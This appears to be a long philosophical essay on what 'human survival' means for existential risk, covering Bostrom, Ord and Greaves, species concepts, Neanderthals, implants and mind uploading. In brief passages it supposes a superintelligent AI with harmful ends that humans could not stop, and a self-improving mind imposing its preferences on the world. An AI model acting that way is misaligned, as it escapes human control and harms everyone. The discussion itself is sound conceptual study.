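# What counts as human survival when people and machines are intertwined

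## What existential risk threatens, and why human-machine systems make it unclear

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value or potential of its future. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. The people who study these risks, mostly philosophers and scientists, try to work out how likely a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, an asteroid impact or a badly designed artificial intelligence is to cause such a catastrophe, and what might make one less likely.

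Any estimate of existential risk depends on what "humanity" is and what has to continue for it to survive. If everyone dies and nothing replaces them, humanity has not survived under any definition. The answer is less clear for human-machine systems, in which people and machines together produce results that neither would produce alone. People might live comfortably while machines make every important decision, or they might replace their organs with devices, one at a time, until no organs remain. Thoughtful people disagree about whether humanity would have survived in these cases. The disagreement matters because the same future can look like the end of the world to one person and a success to another.

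### The definitions of Bostrom and Ord

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Car theft is a personal risk that the owner can endure. Genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global, but humanity can endure it. Existential risks are both global and terminal. "Terminal" covers more than death. A life sentence is terminal for the prisoner because it permanently takes away most of his chance to live the sort of life he wants. Bostrom formally defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

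He reworded this in 2013. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, quotes the newer version, in which an existential risk threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic destruction ...". The definition includes "premature" because extinction will happen eventually anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe. The word "desirable" makes explicit a value judgement that the 2002 wording left implicit.

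Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks more briefly as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction destroys that potential, and so does a permanent collapse of civilization. Ord's third possibility is a civilization that survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A new dark age that eventually ended would not qualify, however awful it was to live through.

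Bostrom defines existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Ord defines it as a threat to "humanity's longterm potential". Neither phrase mentions *Homo sapiens*, and both philosophers intend them to cover at least some non-human successors. A successor here is anything that takes humanity's place and descends from it by biology, design or upbringing.

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds, and in three of them someone is still around afterwards. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into what he calls posthumanity, perhaps because a stable world government has stopped technological progress. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, for instance because a single computer-run mind improved itself faster than everyone else and imposed its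 own preferences. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization evolves, slowly and irreversibly, until the things people value have almost disappeared.

### Four ways to define the catastrophe

Greaves sets out four broad approaches to saying which events count.

The simplest definition starts with the extinction of the human species, which she then amends. The extinction must be premature, for the reason already given. She drops the limit to the human species because she thinks evolution into a new species would be no cause for concern in itself. She also rejects "on Earth", because people who had moved to other planets would still be alive, and she does not think an unrelated alien civilization would make up for the loss. The resulting definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. It still misses cases that worry people just as much, such as a permanent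 world dictatorship under which nearly everyone lives badly.

Greaves therefore turns to a second approach, which defines an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. On this definition, nobody can be sure at the time whether an event is an existential catastrophe. A dictatorship that looked permanent might fall after thirty years, in which case its rise was not one. The definition could also cover helping a stranger across the road, if that led through an unlikely chain of consequences to a dictatorship a century later. Greaves thinks it "arguably a little strange" to call the help a catastrophe, but she does not think this refutes the definition.

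The third approach replaces value with expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Write E for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value if the event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

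In an example with invented numbers, the future is worth 100 as things stand and 0 if humanity dies out. A dictatorship then takes over. It has a 99% chance of lasting forever, which would make the future worth 2, and a 1% chance of falling, which would make it worth 100 again. The expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3. The loss of about 97 exceeds even the stricter threshold of 90, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, although the dictatorship might fall.

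To calculate E(C), Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which interprets "if C happens" in terms of what C would cause rather than what it would reveal. She imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent, while the population, unaware of this, still hopes to overthrow it. When people find out, their estimate of the future collapses, even though the takeover had already done the damage.

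Bostrom and Ord take the fourth approach, loss of potential. Greaves argues that it amounts to the third once potential is defined. If potential means the best future that is still possible, then the dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling has destroyed none, because that future is still possible. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could, the definition excludes the cases in which the danger is that humanity will not act wisely. That leaves expected value as the meaning of potential. Her preferred definition is an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

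### What the definitions leave open

Greaves's analysis settles a lot about probability and time. It does much less to settle what the probabilities are about. Anyone who wants to apply one of these definitions to a particular future still has three things to decide:

1. What is the object of survival, the thing whose continued existence counts as human survival?
2. What is its persistence condition, that is, what must hold over time for the object to count as still existing?
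3. How much value has to be lost?

"Human survival" could mean the survival of at least six things: the biological species; persons; human abilities together with culture and institutions; successors of any kind; human control over the future; or the human-machine system as a whole. People often use "humanity" for more than one of these without distinguishing them. Ord writes that humanity is about two hundred thousand years old, which is the age of *Homo sapiens*. A few pages later he says that a single human alone in the wilderness would be nothing exceptional, and that what set humanity apart was the ability to cooperate, with each generation adding a little to what it had learned from the last. Without that, he points out, people could not have made even a crude iron shovel. He is using "humanity" first for the species and then at least as much for its culture. He had no need to choose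 between them, because the species has so far been the only carrier of the culture.

The expected-value approach still depends on what "humanity" means, because the word appears in E(X). Suppose that capable machines exist at some future date and that the future is then worth 100 (the numbers are again invented), of which the machines would produce 60 even if every biological human vanished. If "humanity" means biological humans, the value at stake is 40, and with α at 50% any event that destroys more than 20 is an existential catastrophe. If "humanity" includes the machines, as Greaves's broad reading would allow provided they are intelligent and sentient, the value at stake is 100 and the threshold is 50. An event that destroys 30 is therefore an existential catastrophe on the narrow reading but not on the broad one.

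In 2002, Bostrom considered the view that a good future should contain as many as possible of the people alive now, since many of them would very much like not to die. On that view, a smooth and successful transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be a major existential disaster, because almost everyone now living would have died by then, unless life extension or the freezing of bodies had saved them. He called this a profound problem about value and left it unresolved.

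Persistence conditions are a separate matter, because people can agree on what an object is and still disagree about when it has ceased to exist. A football club survives the replacement of all its players, but a marriage does not survive the replacement of a spouse. Much of the argument about implants and computer-run minds is over whether human survival is more like the club or the marriage. An upload is a mind run on a computer that reproduces the processing of a particular human brain. Bostrom held that a successful upload would preserve the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness, but someone could accept all of that and still insist that the original person died when their brain was scanned.

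Slow change makes it harder to judge whether humanity has persisted. Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event, and says it is natural to be fairly strict about what counts as one. Founding a self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is not. If people turn into something else over two hundred years, there may be no event in this strict sense. Bostrom's category of "whimpers" can include such gradual changes, but we can't place a change there without first deciding what was supposed to persist.

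How much value must be lost for an event to count as an existential catastrophe is partly a matter of where to draw the line. If a future keeps only 40% of the value it might have had, the 60% loss counts if the threshold α is 50% but not if it is 90%. Requiring the loss to be permanent excludes more cases. Greaves describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tormented people this century, all of whom die without descendants, so that by 2200 life is back to normal. The loss could be as large as the loss from extinction, but her final definition excludes the case because the damage does not last.

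Some critics think the definition of existential risk is already too strict. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, a book on the idea of existential risk, objects that Bostrom's 2002 definition ranks planet-wide mass suffering lower whenever humanity can endure it. The chapter makes Bostrom sound stricter than he is, because his terminal outcomes include some that people live through. Still, the complaint fairly describes how the definition treats a decade of worldwide tyranny, which Bostrom himself lists as endurable.

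A more basic difficulty is that Greaves uses premature extinction as her benchmark, assuming that it would be enormously bad. She acknowledges that this is controversial. On some views in population ethics, it is much less clear how bad it is if future people never exist. On others, preventing suffering matters so much more than creating happiness that extinction may be no loss. People who hold such views will need a different benchmark.

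### Why asteroids raised none of this

According to Bostrom, the impact of a large asteroid or comet was probably the only significant existential risk that humans faced before the middle of the twentieth century. To kill everyone, the object would have to be more than one kilometre across, and probably between three and ten. Such an impact would destroy the species, along with all persons, their languages, their parliaments, their machines, and their control over what came next. Because all six candidates would be lost within a few years of each other, an astronomer can estimate the risk correctly without asking which of them matters.

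Nuclear war is a slightly less clear case, since it could leave bands of survivors with no civilization and no prospect of building another. The species would persist without its institutions. We can still see that this would be a disaster without deciding what counts as human survival, because some of the things that might count would be destroyed and none would benefit.

Existential risk could threaten several different things, and machines can let one of them flourish while another disappears. If machines take over functions from people, people may be healthy, numerous and rich but permanently disempowered, with no influence over where civilization is going and no realistic way to regain it. If machines are built into human bodies, the same persons may live on under the same laws with less and less living tissue. If machines replace people altogether, the culture may thrive after its last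 human member has died. In these cases, an estimate of "the risk to humanity" is incomplete until somebody specifies which of these things is at risk.

People are already intertwined with machines to different degrees, and this usually troubles no one. It helps to distinguish four degrees.

Use is the loosest relationship between people and machines. A diner who adds up a restaurant bill on her phone could do it on paper if the battery died. With dependence, going back to doing without the machine has become impossible or very difficult. When the tills fail in a supermarket, the staff often cannot sell anything, because the prices are in the computer and nobody knows them. In bodily integration, the machine has become part of someone's body, as a pacemaker has. In replacement, the machine does everything a person used to do, and the person is no longer there. For example, lifts once had attendants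 who worked the controls, and now they have buttons.

These degrees do not form a single scale. Someone with a pacemaker may depend less on machines in every other respect than a neighbour with no implant, and a whole society could become dependent on machines without anyone having an implant. The degrees also bear on different questions. Use hardly affects human survival, however survival is defined. Dependence matters most to those who care about human agency, meaning people's practical ability, through their institutions, to set goals, contest decisions and change the arrangements they live under. Bodily integration raises the question of persistence, which is how much of a person or a species can change before it becomes a different one. Replacement raises all the questions about survival if machines replace everybody, but none if they replace only a lift attendant.

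### Six test futures

A useful definition of human survival should cover more than asteroid impacts. It should let us judge whether humans have survived in each of the following imagined futures, and explain why.

- The dependent population: billions of biological humans live well. Machines run production, research and government, and no human decision can change the course.
- The implanted population: over generations, people replace their tissue with devices until none of them is biological. They choose each step, and their institutions are still in their hands.
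- The uploaded population: within ten years everyone goes through a scanner and from then on runs as an upload. The bodies do not survive the process. The uploads govern themselves.
- The composite: biological humans and machines are parts of collectives that compete and multiply as wholes, and no person directs them.
- The reserve: a machine civilization with purposes of its own keeps ten thousand biological humans safe.
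- The heirs: no humans remain. Conscious machines raised on human culture carry on science and art, and they live well.

Each of these cases holds some things fixed so that others can vary, and none is a forecast. The implanted and uploaded populations both end up without biological bodies and with their self-government intact, but the implanted population gets there over generations through many separate choices, and the uploaded population within a decade through a single procedure. Biological humans live on in both the dependent population and the reserve, but the dependent population has billions of them and the reserve has few enough to fit in a small football ground. The composite also has many humans, but the unit that competes and multiplies is the collective.

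The descriptions also include some assumptions that nobody knows how to verify. The example assumes that the heirs are conscious but makes no such assumption about the uploads. A reader who doubts that a computer could be conscious will have to decide how much of the uploads' future depends on consciousness.

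## Survival of the biological species

The most straightforward definition of "humanity" is the biological species *Homo sapiens*. Under this definition, humanity survives as long as at least one member of the species is alive, and ends when the species goes extinct.

The loss of the biological species is close to what people ordinarily mean by human extinction. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, observed that writers on the subject use "existential risk" to mean a risk of this loss more often than they use it in Bostrom's wider sense. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, for example, described an existential risk on its website as one that "threatens the existence of our entire species".

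The definition is also easy to apply, at least in ordinary cases. Torres contrasts it with definitions that depend on humanity's "potential". A transhumanist, who wants technology to take people beyond their present biological limits, may measure potential by productivity and information processing. An anarcho-primitivist may think that people can reach their potential only by returning to hunting and gathering. No fact could settle that dispute, but they could easily agree on whether anyone was still alive.

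The definition gives an odd result when very few people are left. If the last human is an old woman, humanity survives until she dies, although it has no future. Some forecasters avoid this by setting a minimum population. Deciding who counts as a member of *Homo sapiens* is harder.

### What biologists mean by a species

Biologists have never agreed on what a species is. *Biological Species*, Ingo Brigandt's survey of the debate, cites a recent count of 28 definitions. It matters here whether a definition relies on interbreeding, descent or shared traits, but most of the other differences don't.

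On the interbreeding account, a species is a group of populations whose members can breed with each other and not with outsiders. This helps explain how new species arise when two populations become separated, diverge and eventually can no longer exchange genes. The account also has well-known problems. It can't apply to organisms that reproduce without sex, and plants in particular often breed across species boundaries. In a chain of populations, each may be able to interbreed with its neighbours even though the two at the ends can't interbreed with each other.

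Lineage accounts define a species as a single line of ancestors and descendants, linked by reproduction and separate from other such lines. Trait-cluster accounts define it by a set of features that tend to occur together because of interbreeding, a common environment or some other cause. A member need not have every feature, so a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog.

None of these accounts relies on an essence, a property that every member of a species has and nothing else does. Gold's essence, in this sense, is its atomic structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* explains why a species is unlikely to have one. Every member would need the trait for as long as the species lasted, and no other organism could ever have it. But a mutation can remove a trait from one member, and related species inherit many of the same genes. Similar traits can also evolve separately,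 as the thumbs of primates and pandas did.

The philosopher David Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, argued that a species is a historical individual, more like a particular organism than a kind of thing such as gold. He reasoned that species evolve by natural selection, which can spread a trait only if parents pass it to their offspring, so the generations have to form a continuous causal chain through space and time. A species therefore exists in one stretch of history, whereas gold is gold wherever in the universe it occurs. On this view, a person belongs to *Homo sapiens* roughly as a cell belongs to a body.

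Hull's view makes resemblance irrelevant to membership in a species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a species to a family. A boy's best friend may look exactly like him without being his brother. A creature that evolved on another planet and matched us gene for gene would not be a member of *Homo sapiens*, and neither would a machine that behaved just like a person. A child who will never be able to reason or speak is as much a member as anyone else.

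Hull's view is less helpful for deciding how long a species lasts. Brigandt complains that its supporters have never said what makes a species the same individual across evolutionary time. Anyone who treats the species as the thing that survives needs an account of this.

Whether a species is endangered can depend on which account of species is used. Brigandt gives the example of the Alabama sturgeon, which is critically endangered if it is its own species. On another account, it is part of a larger species that is not in danger.

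### Dying out and changing into something else

A species can disappear because all its members die without descendants, or because its descendants change so much that biologists classify them as a new species. Biologists call the second process pseudoextinction. It can happen even though children in every generation resemble their parents, because the change becomes noticeable only over many generations.

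Whether biologists record a pseudoextinction may depend on which fossils they have found. *Evolutionary species and chronospecies*, Steven Carr's teaching material for a university course, describes a single lineage that evolves into a different-looking form. If biologists recognize the connection, they assign both forms to one species. If the intermediate fossils are missing, they may name two species, and the earlier one will seem to have gone extinct.

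According to Brigandt, the only accepted approach today classifies organisms by common ancestry, and new groups arise only when a lineage splits. Under this approach, if all our descendants continued to form one population, they could change beyond recognition over the next million years without becoming a new species.

A split, however, can end a species that has hardly changed. Under a common convention, a species ceases to exist when it splits into two. If settlers on Mars lived apart from the rest of us long enough to become a separate species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct by this convention and two new species would have replaced it, even if people on Earth had not changed. A biologist who instead defines species by interbreeding could say that *Homo sapiens* still lives on Earth and has a new relative on Mars, but the choice of definition would not make anyone better or worse off.

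### Did the Neanderthals survive?

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared around 40,000 years ago. Before disappearing, some had children with *Homo sapiens* who had spread out of Africa. Geneticists usually estimate that people whose ancestry lies outside Africa get about 1 to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Someone with one Neanderthal among their 64 great-great-great-great-grandparents would have inherited about the same share. People of mainly African ancestry generally have less Neanderthal DNA.

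Researchers still disagree about how much of the Neanderthals' disappearance was due to absorption into modern human populations and how much to death through competition, a changing climate or the chance events that threaten small populations. Some Neanderthals were certainly absorbed, because people today carry Neanderthal DNA.

No Neanderthal is alive, so by the test this section applies to humanity, the Neanderthals did not survive. Their combination of traits, including the long, low skull and heavy brow, is gone, but some of their genes survive in living people. Different people carry different pieces, so all living people together carry much more of the Neanderthal genome than any one person does.

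It is less clear that a species was lost when the Neanderthals disappeared. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had fertile offspring together, so a strict interbreeding definition might put them in one species. In that case, the Neanderthals were a regional population of a species that still exists. Many biologists classify them as separate species, and occasional interbreeding doesn't rule this out, since other species interbreed too. The Neanderthal lineage mostly died out, but part of it merged into ours.

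It seems natural to say that they did not survive, and that 2% of someone's genome is a trace of them. The same standard should apply to us. If a future population had 2% of its DNA from *Homo sapiens* and engineers had designed the rest, we would be extinct under the species definition, which is the sensible conclusion.

The example also shows that we can learn little from a population's disappearance about what happened to its members. If the members of a small population all have children with outsiders, and each later generation does the same, then after six generations their descendants have one ancestor in 64 from the original group. The population has vanished, as it would have after a massacre, but everyone in it may have had a long life and a large family.

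### When would a modified person stop being human?

Someone with a pacemaker still belongs to the human species, because she has human parents, can have children with other humans and has nearly all the usual human traits. Much the same is true of someone with a brain implant, even if it changes how she thinks. The interbreeding and lineage accounts don't require members to think in any particular way, and a trait-cluster account allows many exceptions.

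Editing the germ line (the eggs, sperm or embryos whose DNA later generations inherit) raises more difficulties. Changing one gene does no more than an ordinary mutation might. If parents made many changes over many generations, their descendants might eventually be unable to have children with unedited people. Under the interbreeding account, the two groups would then be separate species, though the edited people would still have an unbroken line of human ancestors.

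The philosopher Michael Devitt defends the minority view that species have essences, made up largely of the inner properties that cause their members' typical traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his position among recent attempts to revive essentialism. If he is right, enough gene editing could place a child outside the human species, even if both parents were human.

A person's species membership can also change without any change in the person. Brigandt points out that whether an organism can interbreed with others partly depends on the others. If nearly everyone edited their children's genes and a few families refused, those families might end up in a separate species.

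The most difficult case is someone with no biological tissue at all. Biologists developed their accounts of species for organisms that grow, metabolize and breed, and none of these accounts specifies how much of an organism can be artificial. A person who was born human and later replaced every part of her body has human ancestry but no cells, so it is doubtful that she is a living organism in the biologist's sense.

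If she had her children built in a workshop, their membership of the species would be even more doubtful than hers. Philosophers have raised a similar question about bringing back extinct animals. They ask whether cloning an animal by putting the nucleus of a preserved cell into an egg would count as reproduction, and so continue the lineage. Building children in a workshop would be much further from ordinary reproduction than cloning is.

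If someone replaces her body with machine parts, 1% at a time, biologists can determine how much living tissue remains at each stage but not how much she needs to count as a surviving human. We could draw the line at half the body, at the brain or at the last living cell, but we would need a reason from outside biology to choose one.

### The objection from evolution

Bostrom and Torres both object to identifying humanity with the species, and their arguments have much the same structure:

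1. The end of humanity would be a catastrophe.
2. If humanity is *Homo sapiens*, it ends when *Homo sapiens* has no living members, for whatever reason.
3. *Homo sapiens* could come to have no living members because its descendants had evolved into another species.
4. That need not be a catastrophe.
5. So humanity is not *Homo sapiens*.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Bostrom (2013) defends this premise in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, arguing that we have no reason to think the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". If our descendants could no longer interbreed with people like us, he says, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" and might even be very desirable, depending on what they had become. He adds that permanently ruling out such a change could itself be an existential catastrophe.

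Torres imagines natural selection turning humans, over millions of years, into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, whose members are wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic than we are. They can invent technologies capable of destroying the universe, and they know how to make sure nobody uses them. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, but it is hard to see what has gone wrong. Torres calls this the "Problem of Good Extinction".

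Greaves supports the same premise by asking why human extinction would be worse than another animal species' extinction. She answers that humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being and enough intelligence to develop technology and perhaps settle other planets. A successor species with both traits would have what made humans special.

A defender of the species definition could reject the third premise by appealing to lineage. Torres describes the new species as evolving from ours but doesn't mention a split, so someone who classifies strictly by ancestry would say that *Gedanken experimentus* is still *Homo sapiens* and that no extinction has occurred. This avoids the objection, but it also implies that humanity would survive if evolution instead turned our descendants into placid grazing animals with no language and very little inner life, since they would belong to the same unsplit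 lineage. Most people who worry about human survival would want a definition that distinguishes these two futures.

One could also reject the first premise and hold that humanity does end when *Gedanken experimentus* replaces it, and that this ending is nothing to regret. This view is consistent and keeps the definition simple. But we would then need another way to decide which endings to prevent, and the term "human survival" would no longer describe what we were trying to protect.

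### Can a vague boundary matter?

Someone might reject the fourth premise and argue that losing *Homo sapiens* would be bad even if its successors were admirable. The obvious response is that the loss would not occur at any particular moment, because speciation is usually slow and no generation could say that its parents were human and its children were not.

I don't think much follows from this. -->

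## Survival of persons through implants and uploading

A woman who replaces her body with machine parts, 1% at a time, probably wants to know whether she will still exist at the end, not whether biologists would still class her as *Homo sapiens*. Many people's concern about human survival is much the same. On this view, humanity consists of persons, and it survives if we survive.

"We" has to include both people alive today and later people of the same kind, such as our great-grandchildren. The view therefore needs an account of what each of us is, so that we can determine when one of us has ceased to exist and who else counts as one of us.

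### Organisms or minds

According to animalism, each of us is a human organism. An organism can replace all its matter and remain the same organism, provided its internal organization continues. Some animalists hold that a person stops existing when the organism dies, while others hold that the person continues to exist as a corpse.

According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, held together over time by memory, character and intention. Its supporters disagree about which mental states matter most, how many must carry over from one day to the next, and whether they must stay in the same brain.

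In ordinary life the two theories agree, because a person's mind and organism go everywhere together. Philosophers separate them with an imaginary operation. A surgeon takes out Beth's brain and puts Anna's in its place. The patient who wakes up remembers Anna's childhood, has Anna's temper and plans to return to Anna's job. Most people say that Anna now has Beth's body, as the psychological approach implies. An animalist would normally say that Anna is still her original body, now without a brain, if machines are keeping it alive. Not all animalists accept this. Clas Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025) mentions a version of the biological view on which the organism goes wherever its brain goes.

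Philosophers have not agreed on either a psychological or a biological view of survival. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper, cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which about 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% towards a biological one. Most of the rest were undecided or held some other view.

### Who counts as one of us

Andrea Sauchelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks what these theories imply for warnings about AI. The warnings often concern a superintelligent system, one far better than any human at achieving its ends. Its skill wouldn't guarantee that its ends were harmless, and if they were harmful, we could hardly stop it. But people who make this argument seldom explain who "we" are. If an AI could be one of us, then we might not have gone extinct in a future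 where only AIs survived.

Sauchelli challenges these writers to define "us" widely enough to include our descendants and narrowly enough to exclude a dangerous AI. He tries a definition based on a property he calls H. Every member of *Homo sapiens* has H, and so does any other biological organism properly related to our species. The relation could be descent, and it could also require that the later organisms still appreciate our culture and build on it. Descendants who spoke some of our languages and improved on our technology would have H even if they were a new species, but a computer would not.

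H fits awkwardly with both theories of what we are. On most versions of the psychological approach, H is a property we happen to have and could lose without dying. A transhumanist who expects to live on as an upload can't consistently define existential risk in terms of H, because everybody could lose H and still survive. If the laws of nature require minds like ours to have a biological nervous system, a definition that required one would pick out the right beings, but the nervous system would matter only because of the mind it supported.

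Animalists have to amend their theory to include descendants who belong to another species. Being one of us would then mean being a living organism of *Homo sapiens* or of some properly related species, and Sauchelli doubts that such an open-ended list can describe what we fundamentally are. He also imagines an environment so degraded that people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with machinery. The amended theory implies that these people have gone extinct, even if the procedure works and they later return to biological bodies. He suspects that many who worry about existential risk would disagree, and thinks they would do better to adopt the psychological approach.

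They would also face a new risk. If memory makes each of us the same person over time, then an event that permanently cut everyone off from their past memories would end us all, even if every body stayed healthy.

Whether an AI would be one of us depends on the same choice. On either form of animalism, a non-biological AI can never qualify, whatever it thinks or feels. On the psychological approach, an AI would need whatever unifies our own minds, which might be continuity of memories, intentions, plans and character, along with consciousness. If consciousness requires biological material, only an AI built partly from such material could qualify, and that isn't the kind of AI people usually fear. But if functionalists are right that mental states depend on how a system is organized and not on what it is made of, a silicon system could be one of us.

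How the AIs came to be alone would still matter. Sauchelli imagines that they tried to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental disaster and failed. A functionalist might reasonably find this outcome better than one with no survivors of any kind. If the AIs had killed everyone, the outcome could be a catastrophe even though some of "us" remained. Sauchelli himself doubts that AI systems, at least current ones, can be some of us, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness. He adds that an AI might deserve moral concern anyway, as some animals do.

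His psychological conditions determine whether an AI is the same kind of thing as a human person, but not whether it continues any particular human's life. An AI that had never been a human person could meet them, and so could a conscious visitor from another galaxy. The functionalist version is wide enough to include our descendants, but it could also include a dangerous AI, since a conscious machine with lasting plans could be very dangerous. Uploads have a better claim to continuing a human life, because each at least seems to remember having been one of us.

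### Minds that spread into devices

The psychological approach doesn't specify where a mind ends. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum and recalls its address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it serves the same function as Inga's memory.

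The usual objection is that the notebook is too loosely connected to the rest of Otto. In *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik (2018) point out that the notebook's contents reach him only through his eyes, like any other information about the world. They think brain implants are better examples, because an implant could exchange signals with the brain as one brain region does with another.

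Clark himself has used such a case, in which a silicon chip in Diva's brain restores the ability to do division that she lost through brain damage. Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi discuss her in *The Mind-Technology Problem* (2021), edited by Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito. They agree with Clark that the chip is part of her thinking, and add that it could do the same job wirelessly from outside her body. It would be odd if moving the chip a few centimetres, without changing what it did, removed it from her mind.

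If part of a person's mind already lies in devices, damaging those devices damages the person. For Otto, losing his notebook would be more like having a small stroke than losing an ordinary possession. A failure that wiped the world's data centres could destroy parts of billions of people without touching their bodies, a milder form of the mass memory loss that worried Sauchelli. The same premise would mean that the implanted population, who replace their tissue over generations, are continuing a process that began with notebooks.

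Whether devices strengthen a person may depend on which version of the psychological approach one accepts. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, consider the lifelog, a wearable camera's record of its owner's day, which software can arrange into a story. If continuity of memory is enough, the lifelog helps by recovering what its owner would have forgotten. Other philosophers think a person must also make sense of her life as a narrative. On their view, the lifelog might weaken her by doing this for her, although Turner and Schneider allow that it might equally help her do it.

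None of this shows that a person could move entirely into her devices. Schneider and Corabi stress that extending a mind is different from surviving. A brain and a remote computer could form a single thinking system, but the person might still die if the computer took over completely. The part of the mind outside the head also might not be conscious. Clark and Chalmers both doubt that consciousness extends that far, though they think other parts of the mind do.

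Real implants are modest by comparison. The most common is the cochlear implant, which converts sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. By 2022 surgeons had fitted more than a million. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University turned the attempted speech of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly into text at about 62 words a minute, using electrodes in her brain. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The recipient, a man paralysed below the shoulders, used it to move a cursor and play chess. By September 2025 the company reported twelve recipients.

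Those devices carry signals into or out of a working nervous system. An artificial hippocampus would come closer to replacing part of the brain, though it would still be far from replacing a whole one. The hippocampus helps form new memories. In 2021, Schneider and Corabi reported that an artificial version from Theodore Berger's laboratory had worked in primates and was in human trials, with its processor still outside the body.

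### One neuron, then the next

Chalmers separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the person who was uploaded. He approaches the first by imagining a very slow procedure.

1. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron in a patient's brain and learns how the neuron responds to its signals.
2. The device takes the neuron's place and sends the same signals to its neighbours. The rest of the brain works as before, and so the patient behaves as before.
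3. More devices replace the next neuron, and the next, until no biological neurons remain.
4. The patient was conscious at the start. Her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed throughout.
5. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron, or some part of one, made the difference between a rich inner life and none. This is very hard to believe.
6. If it faded, then at some stage she might have seen only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. She would have been badly wrong about her own experience, with nothing amiss in how her brain functioned.
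7. So her consciousness most likely stayed throughout.

The argument assumes that a device can copy everything relevant that a neuron does, which Chalmers admits is a substantive claim. Its weakest step is probably the sixth. The patient says nothing has changed, but she would say so whatever had happened to her experience, because the devices send her mouth the same signals her neurons would have sent. Someone who thinks consciousness is essentially biological can reply that a fading mind would look the same from outside. Chalmers answers that nobody understands how neurons produce consciousness either, and that we know of no difference in principle that would let neurons produce it but not silicon.

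Schneider proposes a "chip test" of whether silicon can support consciousness. Surgeons replace a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness with a silicon chip, and researchers ask the patient whether anything is missing. If chip after chip failed, that would be good evidence that silicon is the wrong material. Success would be weaker evidence that silicon works, because a patient whose chip perfectly duplicated the old tissue's function would report that nothing was missing, whether or not the experience remained.

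To show that the person survives as well, Chalmers imagines that doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is natural to think that Dave is still Dave after the first month. If each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, then the wholly artificial Dave at the end is the same person as the original. Anyone who denies this has to say that one of the replacements killed him. Since the replacements can be made as small as we like, they would eventually have to say that losing a single neuron can be fatal, even though neurons die in everyone's brain.

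Arguments of this form can go wrong. Removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, yet eventually the heap is gone. Perhaps Dave survives a little less each month and is dead by the end, though he didn't die on any particular day. Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might then be killing us gradually too. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, particularly if Dave stays awake with an unbroken stream of consciousness.

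### Scanning and copying

Everyone in the uploaded population goes through a scanner within ten years, and they don't have 100 months each. In one version of the procedure that Chalmers describes, technicians destroy the original brain by freezing and slicing it, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer.

The worry about destructive uploading is easier to see if we suppose that the scanner leaves the original unharmed. There are then two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave goes home to Dave's house and friends, and it seems natural to say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave.

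Schneider makes the same objection in *Artificial You* (2019), which Nautilus excerpted. Many transhumanists hold that a person is a pattern, roughly the program that her brain runs. Two things can have the same pattern at once, as two copies of a book do, but they can't both be the same person. We might add the requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. This identifies BioDave as Dave, but it also means that nobody survives by uploading, since the upload starts up somewhere else.

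One reply is that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely. BioDave, the biological original, is Dave if he is alive, and otherwise DigiDave, the upload, is. This gives the answer people tend to want in each case, but it makes DigiDave's identity depend on whether someone else is still alive.

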